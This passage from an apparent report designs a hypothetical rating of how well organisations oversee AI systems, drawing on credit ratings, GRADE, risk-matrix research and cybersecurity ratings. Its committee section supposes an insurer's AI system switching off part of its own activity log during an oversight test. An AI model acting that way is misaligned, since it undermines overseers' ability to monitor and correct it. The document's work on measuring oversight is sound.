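### Numbers, ranges or rankings

Publishing a number lets critics find the step they dispute and lets a later rater score the forecast. It also lets a regulator see whether the estimated risk is above 1 in 1,000, which the word "moderate" does not. Rounding forecasts into a few verbal grades loses accuracy, even on subjects as complicated as world politics.

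However, readers tend to remember the number and forget the uncertainty. The invented insurer's 1% could be anything from 0.03% to 32%, but it would look as precise as the figures in S&P's default table. A published range would at least make that difference visible. It should also show how much the experts disagree, because a split between 1% and 30% means something different from agreement on 10%.

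A causal model can rank two risks reliably even when its estimate of each is very uncertain. Suppose two offices use the same claims system and the same auditors, but reviewers miss 20% of planted errors in the first office and 80% in the second. If the model's other four steps are the same for both offices, it gives them yearly risks of 0.4% and 1.6%. If each of those four steps could be wrong by a factor of two, the first office's risk could be from 0.025% to 6.4%, and the second's from 0.1% to 26%. These ranges overlap, but the second office is still four times as risky because any error in the shared steps changes both risks by the same factor.

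That advantage disappears if the offices use different systems or auditors, because the errors would no longer cancel. A ranking also can't show whether the better office is safe enough. Neither expert judgment nor causal models can support a single headline probability for a hazard like this one, so a rater should publish the estimate for each step and a range for the total. The rater should rank two organisations only where the order holds across the plausible values.

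## How could a rating of oversight erosion be built?

A rater could grade how well people oversee a particular AI system today and whether their ability to do so is improving or declining, even though no rater can give a trustworthy probability that people will lose control of AI. No agency uses the illustrative design below, and its grades, cut-offs and companies are hypothetical.

### What gets a grade

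The rating covers one organisation's oversight of one AI system, such as the home insurer's oversight of its claims system or a developer's oversight of the agents that write its code. A single grade for a whole company would mix careful departments with careless ones. The grade reflects how well the organisation can find and correct the system's serious errors, and how well it can carry on without the system. A serious error is one that would leave a customer or another outsider materially worse off.

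A rating of oversight erosion is narrower than a rating of total danger. A system that makes ten serious errors a year under poor oversight may hurt fewer people than one that makes ten thousand under good oversight. But the number of errors can jump when a supplier updates the model, and oversight then determines how many of the new errors get through.

The grade describes the organisation on the date of its latest test. Like the World Bank's governance scores, it does not require a forecast of when harm will come. The rater repeats the test every year, and sooner if the organisation changes its AI system. A separate outlook covers the next three years.

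### Five grades with written anchors

A label such as "adequate" leaves each inspector to decide what it means. Every grade therefore needs an anchor, a description specific enough that two inspectors visiting the same office would usually choose the same grade. Fitch Ratings wrote such anchors for its climate score.

| Grade | Serious errors that people stop or put right | Time to resume essential work without the AI | What an inspector would typically find |
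|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% or more | Within a week | Staff regularly do the work by hand and overrule the system for good reasons |
| Adequate | 50% to 90% | Within a month | Reviewers look at the evidence, though busy periods strain them |
| Weakened | 20% to 50% | Within six months | Reviewers rely on summaries, and a few experienced people catch most of the errors |
| Nominal | 5% to 20% | Within two years | People approve decisions that they could rarely challenge |
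| Lost | Under 5% | Longer, or nobody knows how | Nobody on the staff can judge the system's work or replace it |

The worse of the two measures sets the grade. An office that catches 95% of errors but would need a year before it could work without its AI gets Nominal, because its managers would have to keep the system running even if reviewers found it failing. For some services, such as a chatbot that recommends films, closing for a while is a good enough fallback, and the rater would instead time how long closing takes.

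The grades are words because people tend to average numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that a ranking gives an order but no distances, so adding or multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. For example, a runner who finishes first and third has the same average rank as one who finishes second twice, but their average speeds may differ.

The cut-offs are absolute, like the Future of Life Institute's, partly because several AI developers define acceptable risk relative to their competitors'. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that such comparisons could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

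No grade marks the level that society should accept. A regulator might accept a grade of Weakened for a system that sorts holiday photographs but require Strong for one that sets doses in a hospital.

### Choosing the factors

Three factors determine the share of errors that people stop or put right:

- the share of serious errors that reach a reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer catches
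- the share of caught errors that the organisation then corrects.

An auditor can measure all three by planting errors and following each one to the end. The auditor can measure the time to resume work by running a drill with the AI switched off.

This leaves out many of the indicators a rater could collect, including review times, reversal rates and the number of reviewers. Krisper warns that two strongly correlated factors provide little more information than one. If the insurer's reviewers catch only 20% of errors because they have four minutes for each claim, scoring both the minutes and the catch rate would count one weakness twice. The rater can still watch review times, which company logs record daily, and bring the next test forward if the times suddenly fall.

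A short list of factors may also omit something important, and Krisper notes that such omissions are hard to detect with any method. One likely omission here is agenda control, where an AI decides which options people see. An auditor could test for it by removing a good repair firm from the AI's shortlist and checking whether anyone notices.

### Averages, products and weakest links

The rule for combining factors can change which organisation looks safer. Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have people check their AI agents' actions. The developers correct every error that these checkers catch.

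| Developer | Actions reviewed | Errors caught in reviewed actions | Average | Weakest link | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 27% |
| Birch | 40% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 32% |
| Cedar | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 12% |

If errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed actions, the product is the share of all errors that the developer stops. Out of 1,000 errors, Alder's reviewers see 900 and catch 270, while Birch's see 400 and catch 320. The average gives Alder and Birch the same score, even though Birch stops more errors.

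The weakest-link rule uses only the lowest factor. It correctly ranks Birch above Alder, but it also ranks Cedar above Alder, although Alder stops more than twice as many errors. A developer with one poor factor can stop more errors than a developer with two mediocre ones.

Using an average also encourages companies to make the wrong improvements. If Alder reviewed all of its actions instead of 90%, its average would rise by five points, but the share of errors it stops would rise by only three, to 30%. Raising its catch rate from 30% to 40% would add the same five points to the average but increase the share of errors stopped by nine points, to 36%. A company focused on its average would have no reason to prefer the second change, and extra reviews are probably easier to arrange than better ones.

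The product also has a weakness, because errors may not be equally common in reviewed and unreviewed actions. Birch may review only 40% of its actions because it picks the riskiest ones. If those contain 70% of its errors, review stops 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of all its errors, and its rating rises from Weakened to Adequate. The first factor in the design is therefore the share of *errors* that reach a reviewer, not the share of *actions*.

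Multiplication suits factors that form a chain, where an error must pass through every step. The time it takes to resume work isn't part of that chain, and multiplying a percentage by a number of months would give a meaningless result. The weakest-link rule makes more sense for that measure, since good error-catching does little to shorten a shutdown.

### The trouble with risk matrices

Many organisations would instead put oversight erosion on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with a colour in each cell. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that such grids can rank risks in the wrong order.

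Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks get the highest frequency rating. The one-ounce leak gets a negligible severity rating, which makes it a medium risk overall, while the ten-pound leak is a high risk. But the one-ounce leak adds up to 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the ten-pound leak.

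Better cell borders cannot fully fix this. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that if risk is likelihood times severity, points of equal risk lie on a curve, while cell borders are straight. Every such curve therefore cuts across cells, and some points in a "higher" cell carry less risk than some in a "lower" one. Cox proved that a three-by-three grid in three colours can meet a few basic consistency rules only if the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow.

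Risk matrices rank hazards least reliably when severe events are rare and mild ones common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example of a two-by-two grid in which frequency falls as severity rises. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and frequency is always 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. Both are low, so the grid rates the hazard a low risk, and severity times frequency is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05. The grid rates it a medium risk, but severity times frequency is only 0.035, a quarter as much.

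Vatanpour and colleagues tested a risk matrix on infections from blood transfusions in Canada. Its "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but it did not rank any of the real infections in the wrong order. It did so only when the researchers added artificial cases that fitted the pattern in the data. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. Krisper goes further and would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods.

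A grid would be a bad way to rate oversight. Suppose a rater looks at the share of its actions a developer reviews and the share of errors it catches in those actions, and calls each factor high if it is at least 50% and low otherwise. A developer that reviews 95% of its actions and catches 10% of the errors in them has one high factor and one low one, so its oversight is "medium". A developer at 45% on both has "low" oversight, even though it stops about 20% of errors and the first stops only 9.5%.

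Careful design can remove some of these faults. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic scales, on which each category covers risks several times larger than the one before. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, address a different fault in weather warnings. Suppose a forecaster issues a yellow warning when any category of rain reaches a 10% chance. A forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme rain then produces no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. A forecast of 11% for moderate rain and nothing worse produces a yellow one. Their solution uses nested categories, such as "moderate or worse", and rules under which a warning can never become milder as the danger grows.

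The oversight design follows the same principle, because improving any factor never lowers the grade. It also multiplies the measured percentages before converting the result to a word, which avoids the ranking errors of a grid. The grades are still coarse. An office that stops 51% of errors and one that stops 89% both get Adequate, though the first lets through more than four times as many. The rater should therefore publish the percentage next to the grade.

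### A separate grade for the evidence

Two offices could both be rated Adequate, one after an independent test with 1,000 planted errors and the other after an interview with its manager. Readers need a second mark, for the strength of the evidence, to tell them apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a related scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits of leading developers, but finance and medicine have used such marks for much longer.

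Moody's developed its V Scores in 2008 for structured finance, such as mortgage securities. In American Banker's *Assessing Analytic Uncertainties*, the agency explains that the scores measure how far analysts can trust the assumptions behind a rating, from 1 for low uncertainty to 5 for high. They cover the historical data, the quality of disclosure, the complexity of the deal and its models, and the deal's governance.

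For historical data, Japanese car loans scored 1, American car loans 2 and American credit cards 3. Both American markets had long records, but their data included no recession as severe as the one then under way, while Japan's covered a long slump. Years of smooth operation with an AI system are similarly weak evidence of what reviewers would do when the system starts to fail.

Moody's rule for combining scores is less convincing. Moody's gives each component the score of its worst part so that a single weakness will count, but then takes a simple average of the four components. A deal with a 5 for its data and a 1 for each of the other three components would score (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2, the same as ordinary American car loans.

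Moody's also publishes Parameter Sensitivities, which show how far the initial rating would move if key assumptions changed. In American Banker's *Moody's Modifies New SF Measures*, the agency's structured-finance credit chief distinguishes this sensitivity from uncertainty about the assumptions themselves. The distinction is worth copying because a catch rate may be very uncertain without affecting the grade, if every plausible value leads to the same grade.

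Medicine's system, GRADE, fits oversight better because it deals with many kinds of evidence. More than 100 organisations have endorsed it, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. GRADE rates the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, all of which have counterparts in a test of oversight.

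| Reason to lower the level | In medicine | In a rating of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | A trial's design may have distorted its result | The company chose which files the auditor tested |
| Imprecision | Few patients took part, so the range is wide | The auditor planted only a few errors |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree | Catch rates differ widely between similar offices |
| Indirectness | The patients or outcomes differ from those that matter | Reviewers checked an older model than the one now in use |
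| Publication bias | Unfavourable studies may be missing | The company may publish only the tests it passes |

In the illustration, a blind test by an outside auditor would start at high, and the company's own logs and policies would start at low. GRADE also lets reviewers raise the level in rare cases, such as when an effect is very large. A fall in the catch rate from 80% to 20% might qualify, because a few flaws in the test are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

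*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines certainty of evidence as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. In one of its examples, steroids prevent 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with a 95% range from 6 to 52. If doctors consider 10 deaths the smallest difference that matters, reviewers lower the certainty rating because the range crosses that threshold. They don't lower it if the threshold is 5, because the whole range is above 5.

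For oversight, a rater can use the grade boundaries as thresholds. If an office's reviewers catch and correct 55 of 100 planted errors, the 95% range for their rate is about 45% to 65%. That range crosses the 50% boundary between Weakened and Adequate, so the rater lowers the evidence grade by one level. If they catch and correct 550 of 1,000, the range is 52% to 58%, and the rater keeps the evidence grade unchanged.

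To rate a whole body of evidence, GRADE users usually take the lowest level among the outcomes critical to the decision. The oversight rating likewise takes the lower of its two measures, which avoids the flaw in the V Score's average. Rating still depends heavily on judgment. BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that two people can reasonably assess the same evidence differently, and that GRADE mainly requires them to show why.

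### Should thin evidence limit the grade?

When Moody's introduced V Scores, it left open whether a security with a poor score should be able to get its top rating. Agencies do limit ratings in some such cases. Fitch Ratings (2016) lists poor or limited data among the reasons it may cap a structured-finance rating or be unable to assign one. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fitch Sets Rating Cap at ‘A’ for MBS Backed by NPLs* reports a cap of A on securities backed by loans that borrowers have stopped repaying. One of Fitch's reasons was adverse selection, the risk that sellers will offload the loans they know to be worst. AI developers also know far more about their systems' faults than outsiders do.

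In the illustration, oversight can be rated Strong only when the evidence is rated high or moderate. Otherwise the grade is capped at Adequate, with a note that a cap applies. The drawback is that a reader who sees Adequate cannot tell from the grade alone whether the oversight or the evidence is mediocre. But many readers will look only at the headline, and a mistaken Strong could persuade a hospital or a regulator to stop checking. Low grades have no similar limit. A wrongly low grade is unfair to the company, but the company can usually correct it by allowing a better test.

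With even less evidence, a rater should sometimes refuse to give a grade. According to Fitch Ratings' *The Rating Process* (2023), the agency assigns no rating if information is insufficient, and withdraws an existing rating if the information becomes insufficient. The European Union (2024) legally requires credit rating agencies to do the same when poor data raise serious questions about whether a rating would be credible. Agencies must also state prominently whether they consider the information satisfactory, how far they have verified it, and whether historical data are limited. A rating of AI oversight would have to disclose limited historical data for years.

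### What should silence cost?

Suppose the insurer refuses to let an auditor plant errors. The rater knows that a reviewer checks every draft and that the insurer corrects 95% of the errors it catches, but doesn't know what share of all errors it catches.

One option is to score the missing factor as zero. Stelling and colleagues do this when they grade developers' safety frameworks, and seven of the twelve companies get 0% for involving internal auditors. Zero is reasonable there because they are grading what the documents commit a company to do. In a rating of oversight, zero would mean that reviewers catch nothing, which is almost certainly false. Companies may also have good reasons not to publish this information, since a list of the errors reviewers tend to miss would help anyone trying to get a fraudulent claim past them.

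Ignoring the gap is worse. Suppose four companies have catch rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the rater gives any company that doesn't disclose the average of those that do. If all four disclose, the average is 50%, so the two weakest companies gain by withholding their results. The average of the other two is then 70%, so the company at 60% gains by withholding too. Only the best company still discloses, and the rater credits all four with 80%.

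Giving silent companies the lowest plausible score reverses those incentives. If silent companies were scored at 20%, the companies at 80%, 60% and 40% would all do better by disclosing.

The illustration uses the lowest plausible value, clearly labeled as an assumption. If the worst catch rate at comparable companies is 10% and the best is 90%, the insurer stops between 9.5% and 85.5% of errors. The rater would publish "Nominal (catch rate withheld)" and add that the grade could be as high as Adequate if the missing result were good. The European Union similarly requires credit rating agencies to publish best-case and worst-case versions with their ratings.

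A company with legitimate secrets could show its results to the rater in confidence, as borrowers do with credit agencies. The rater would then publish the grade and the level of evidence but not the list of missed errors. Some companies may be unable to afford an audit, and the low grade would be harsh on them, but a basic test with 100 planted errors should be cheap enough for most.

In the illustration, the rater assumes the worst about a company that stays silent, although refusing to rate it might seem more honest. Refusal works in credit because a borrower without a rating may find it harder to borrow. A company that uses AI might lose nothing by having no oversight grade, so one that expected a bad grade could escape it by not cooperating. The rater refuses only when nobody has the evidence, for instance because no one has yet devised a fair test for that kind of work.

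### An outlook before a downgrade

Some declines are clear long before they reach a grade boundary. Suppose a developer's reviewers check every action, and the developer corrects every error they catch. The reviewers catch 80% of errors at first, but that rate falls by a tenth of its value each year, so after five years it is 80% × 0.9⁵, or about 47%.

The rater assigns a negative outlook if the current trend would take the developer into a lower grade within three years.

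| Year | Catch rate | Projection for three years later | Grade | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | No trend yet | Adequate | Stable |
| 1 | 72% | 52% | Adequate | Stable |
| 2 | 65% | 47% | Adequate | Negative |
| 3 | 58% | 43% | Adequate | Negative |
| 4 | 52% | 38% | Adequate | Negative |
| 5 | 47% | 34% | Weakened | Stable |

The outlook turns negative three years before the grade falls. During those years the developer probably still employs people who can do the work and teach others, so the warning comes while the decline is relatively easy to reverse.

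Waiting until the second year also makes a false alarm less likely. With 100 planted errors a year, the first year's fall could be due to chance, but a fall from 80 to 65 would happen only about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. A rater who planted 400 errors a year could be fairly confident that the first fall was real.

The final row shows a flaw in the rule. The outlook returns to stable in year five because the projected 34% is still within Weakened, even though the decline has not slowed. The word "stable" alone would mislead readers, which is another reason to publish the catch rate and its history.

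### When a committee disagrees with the formula

A formula cannot cover everything auditors find. Suppose an auditor finds that the insurer's AI system switched off part of its own activity log during the test. Someone has to decide how much this undermines the measured catch rate.

Fitch gives such decisions to committees of five to nine voters, normally with at least one member from outside the analysts' field. A committee may vary how it applies the published criteria to a particular borrower, but it must disclose the variation and its effect on the rating. If the case calls for a different method, Fitch requires new or amended criteria, so a committee can't invent a method for one company.

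The oversight rating would adopt these rules and also limit the committee to moving the grade by one step. The committee would publish the formula's grade, the final grade, the reason for any difference, and what evidence would reverse it. If committees kept departing from the formula for the same reason, the rater would rewrite the criteria.

Fitch's committees decide by consensus and normally keep no record of individual votes. That may encourage frank discussion, but it hides disagreement, which is informative when there is little evidence. A five-to-four vote for Adequate should worry a reader more than a unanimous one. The rater could publish the split without naming the voters, along with a summary of the discussion. The European Union already requires such a summary when an agency changes a country's rating.

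For the insurer in its fourth year, with an ordinary test and no tampering, the published rating might look like this.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Serious errors stopped or put right | 100% reach a reviewer × 20% caught × 95% corrected = 19% (Nominal) |
| Time to resume work without the AI | About nine months, to hire and train some 290 people (Nominal) |
| Formula's grade | Nominal |
| Evidence for the error figure | Moderate: a blind test, lowered one level because the range of 13% to 27% crosses a boundary |
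| Evidence for the time to resume | Low: the company's own staffing plan, with no drill |
| Overall evidence grade | Low |
| Sensitivity | If reviewers catch 29% of errors, that measure rises to Weakened, but the slow recovery keeps the grade at Nominal |
| Outlook | Negative: another three years of the same decline would leave about 5% of errors caught, and the grade would fall to Lost |
| Committee's change | None |

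In the first year, when reviewers caught 80% of planted errors and the manual claims desk was still open, the same formula would have put the share of errors stopped at 76%. If the desk could have taken over within a month, the grade would have been Adequate.

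## How can a rating be tested before the harm arrives?

The home insurer's grade of Nominal could be wrong, and years might pass before a serious failure revealed the mistake. Credit agencies can also be wrong about any single borrower, but they rate thousands and can wait to see which default. A rater of AI oversight needs tests that give results sooner, but most of those tests provide weaker evidence.

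### How agencies check credit ratings

The one-year default rates given earlier come from S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025), which also follows each group of companies for longer. These are the five-year results for companies rated on 1 January 2020.

| Grade on 1 January 2020 | Companies | Defaults by the end of 2024 | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
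| AAA, AA and A | 1,763 | 0 | 0.0% |
| BBB | 1,823 | 10 | 0.5% |
| BB | 1,283 | 43 | 3.4% |
| B | 2,056 | 222 | 10.8% |
| CCC and below | 236 | 151 | 64.0% |

The grades ranked the groups correctly, though individual ratings can be badly wrong. Silicon Valley Bank had a BBB+ rating one year before it collapsed in March 2023.

Five years is also too short to catch the slowest failures. Eight companies that started with a AAA rating have defaulted since 1981, including Eastman Kodak and General Motors. They defaulted after 18 years on average, and none within the first five, so a five-year test would have counted all eight ratings as successes.

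Agencies also publish transition tables, which show how often companies move between grades. These are some of S&P Global's one-year averages for 1981 to 2024.

| Grade at start of year | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Defaulted | No longer rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | – | 87.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| BBB | 3.1% | 87.3% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| B | 4.7% | 75.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 12.4% |

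Companies change grade far more often than they default, so a transition table can reveal some problems early. In KBRA's *Global Rating Stability and Transition Study*, which covers 2011 to 2025, 8.1% of the agency's ratings rose over one year and 2.3% fell. Such an imbalance may mean that the first grades were too cautious or that the borrowers became safer. The table cannot show which, because the agency itself decides on upgrades.

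The last column also matters because an agency's record could look better if companies with worsening finances dropped out of it. S&P keeps tracking such companies. Big Lots, an American retailer, had no rating when it defaulted in 2024, but S&P still counted the default against the investment-grade rating that Big Lots had held in 2020. KBRA includes ratings that its clients chose not to publish. A safety rater should also track companies that drop out and include unpublished ratings.

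### Good ranking, wrong numbers

The accuracy ratio, which S&P calls the Gini ratio, measures how well grades rank companies. Suppose a rater grades 100 companies and ten of them default.

| Grade | Companies | Defaults | Default rate | Running share of companies | Running share of defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle | 30 | 3 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Strong | 50 | 1 | 2% | 100% | 100% |

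Plotting the last two columns against each other gives a curve. If the grades were random, the weakest 20% of companies would have about 20% of the defaults, and the curve would be a straight diagonal with an area of 0.5 beneath it. The area under the actual curve is 0.06 + 0.225 + 0.475 = 0.76. Perfect grades would put all ten defaults among the ten lowest-rated companies, for an area of 0.95. The accuracy ratio compares the two improvements over chance:

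(0.76 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.26 / 0.45 = 58%

Pairing each of the ten companies that defaulted with each of the 90 that didn't gives the same number. The defaulter has the lower grade in 603 of the 900 pairs and the higher grade in 83, and (603 − 83) / 900 is 58%.

This measures discrimination, the ability to rank those who later fail below those who do not, but not calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the rater had told lenders to expect default rates of 3%, 1% and 0.2%, every figure would have been ten times too low and the accuracy ratio would still be 58%. A rater who gave every company a 10% chance of default would have been right on average but would not have helped lenders choose between companies.

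Lenders can make up for poor calibration by looking up past default rates, but readers of a safety rating have none to look up.

The accuracy ratio also becomes erratic when defaults are few. Since 1981, S&P's one-year ratio for all companies has had a standard deviation of about 5 points. For financial companies, which default much less often, it is almost 20 points.

### Why nine companies are too few

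Suppose a safety rater sorts AI developers into two grades and expects a serious incident each year at 1% of the better group and 3% of the worse one. Researchers commonly design a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of company-years needed in each group is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

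The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.03, n is 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 764 company-years per group and 1,528 in total. The nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades would take about 170 years to supply that much data, and longer if harm appears late or one shared flaw affects several developers at once.

A rater can shorten the wait by rating more things. A thousand workplaces would supply 1,528 observations in under two years, although many of the workplaces might depend on the same AI model. A rater can also count more frequent events. If the rates in the two groups were 10% and 30%, each group would need only about 59 company-years, and nine developers could supply enough for both groups in 13 years.

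### Do two inspectors give the same grade?

One test requires no harm at all. Two inspectors visit the same offices separately, and the rater compares their grades.

Simple agreement can mislead. Suppose each inspector rates 90 of 100 offices Adequate and ten Weakened, and they agree on 82. If both had handed out those grades at random, they would have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% anyway. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of reliability, corrects for this:

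alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Here alpha is 1 − 18/18 = 0. If the inspectors had agreed on 94 offices, it would be 1 − 6/18 = 0.67. That is about the minimum for even tentative conclusions, according to the convention that *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) applies to ratings of companies' social and environmental conduct. A value above 0.8 is preferable.

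Agreement between inspectors means little unless they work independently. When Stelling and colleagues scored developers' safety frameworks, two researchers each scored part of the criteria, two more reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This process probably improved the scores, but it doesn't show that a separate team would have reached the same ones. A rater should record each inspector's grade before any discussion.

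High agreement between the two inspectors would show that the written anchors are clear, but both could still be wrong about the same office, for instance because they trusted the same tidy paperwork.

### When rating companies disagree

ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as pollution, working conditions and how the board is run. Berg and colleagues compared six providers' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of providers ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the ratings are unrelated. Alpha for all six was 0.55. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

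To explain the gap, Berg and colleagues sorted the providers' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each provider combined them into a rating. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts.

| Source | What it means | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Providers judge the same thing differently, for example labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases | 56% |
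| Scope | One provider includes something that another leaves out, such as lobbying | 38% |
| Weight | Providers give the same thing different importance | 6% |

The results were similar with 2017 data and with another organisation's list of categories. Agreeing on every weight would therefore remove very little of the disagreement between providers. Raters of AI oversight would do better to agree first on how to run their tests, because a rater who plants easy errors could report a catch rate of 80% for the same office where a rater who plants hard ones reports 40%.

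Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. A company that did well in one of a provider's categories tended to do well in that provider's other categories, and this accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores. An oversight rater could reduce the effect by having different people run the planted-error test and the drill without AI.

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, another project that scores developers, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Much of this difference is what Berg calls scope, because Stelling and colleagues graded only what the companies' frameworks commit them to do, while other raters also consider published research and documents about individual models.

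Agreement also doesn't show that raters are right. Before 2008, credit agencies wrongly gave top grades to many of the same mortgage securities. ESG providers could reach agreement by adopting one standard method, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure and make that measure easier for companies to manipulate.

### Do cybersecurity ratings predict breaches?

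Cybersecurity ratings are probably the closest precedent for testing a safety rating against real events. Bitsight, which sells them, checks an organisation's systems from the outside for problems such as outdated software and signs of infection. In *Risky Business*, Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) used 3.2 billion Bitsight measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations to argue that outsiders can compare security this way.

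The insurance broker Marsh McLennan then checked whether Bitsight's ratings predicted attacks. Its *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* compares the ratings at the start of each year with the attacks that the broker's clients reported to their insurers from 2018 to 2021. The data cover almost 16,000 company-years, with an incident rate of 2.35%, or about 375 incidents.

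| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

It was important to use ratings from before the incidents, because an attack could otherwise have lowered the victim's rating and made it look like a good prediction. The ratings are still weak evidence about any one company. If 1.5% of companies in the top band had an incident each year, 7.2% of those in the bottom band would, so nearly 93% of the bottom band would have no incident that year.

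Marsh McLennan also found that four of the rating's components predicted incidents better than the overall score did. The best predictor was how quickly an organisation fixes known flaws in its software. The overall score gave these four components too little weight, and Bitsight planned to account for this when updating its formula. A safety rater could learn a lot from a similar test, but would need to test the new formula on later incidents, since weights chosen to fit old incidents will fit them well.

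It is unclear who paid for the study, but both companies had an interest in the result. Marsh McLennan did not share its claims data with Bitsight, which supplied the ratings. However, InsuranceNewsNet's *BitSight and Marsh McLennan Collaborate to Bolster Organizations' Cybersecurity Performance* describes an earlier partnership in which Marsh McLennan's analysts would use those ratings with clients.

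Other research has similar ties to rating companies. Bitsight's own study of 27,458 companies and 2,671 breaches found that companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to suffer a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or higher. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce Cyber Risk with the Predictive Power of Security Ratings*, another joint study with Marsh McLennan, reports seven factors that predict breaches. One of the three researchers behind *Risky Business* worked at Bitsight. The findings agree, and the ratings probably do contain real information, but a test by someone with no financial interest in the ratings would be more convincing.

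A rating can also predict one kind of incident better than another. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) estimated the likelihood of breaches from the technologies visible on organisations' websites, and found that victims of ransomware differed in key ways from victims of cyber incidents in general. An AI safety rating that predicted data leaks might predict loss of oversight poorly.

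### Early events that could test an AI rating

AI raters could test their ratings against smaller and earlier events instead of catastrophes, as long as they allow for the ways each kind of event can mislead.

A rating can be tested against reported incidents, but reporting is uneven. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) lists inconsistent reporting as a limitation of breach data, and AI incident data have the same problem. Suppose one developer has ten incidents and detects nine, while another has 30 and detects six. If both report everything they find, the safer developer will report more incidents.

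Outsiders can more easily check for broken commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. But this check favors companies that promise little. A company that keeps 18 of 20 demanding promises may be more careful than one that makes only two easy promises and keeps both.

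Audit findings could be the best way to test ratings of oversight, provided that the audit doesn't repeat the test behind the grade. Suppose the rater grades claims offices by planting errors. A year later, an auditor who doesn't know the grades could reopen a random sample of closed files and look for real errors. If 1% of files from well-rated offices and 5% from badly rated ones contained a serious error, about 280 files from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The offices should use the same AI system, or the result might reflect differences in the quality of the AI's drafts. The auditor would also need files from many offices, because errors within one office tend to be related.

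A good result would show that the rating predicts ordinary uncorrected errors. We would still have to assume that it also predicts rare, severe failures, which might have different causes.

### Forecasts that come due next year

A rater can also publish short-term forecasts that follow from the grades, then score them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. In this invented example, the rater forecasts whether reviewers at four offices will catch fewer than half of planted errors next year.

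| Office | Forecast probability | Did it happen? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 3 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The Brier score is 0.30 / 4 = 0.075. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the rater did much better, though four forecasts are far too few to prove skill.

The Brier score rewards both discrimination and calibration, but it barely separates forecasters on rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, someone who always forecasts 1% will score 0.0099 on average, and someone who always forecasts 3% will score 0.0103. The second forecast is three times too high, but it would take a very large number of forecasts to detect the difference in scores. The rater should therefore choose events with a reasonable chance of going either way, such as whether an office will pass its next drill without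 AI.

The rater should avoid forecasting its own downgrades, since it could make those forecasts come true. Even an excellent score on one-year questions would not show that the rater can forecast twenty years ahead.

### Rating old cases again

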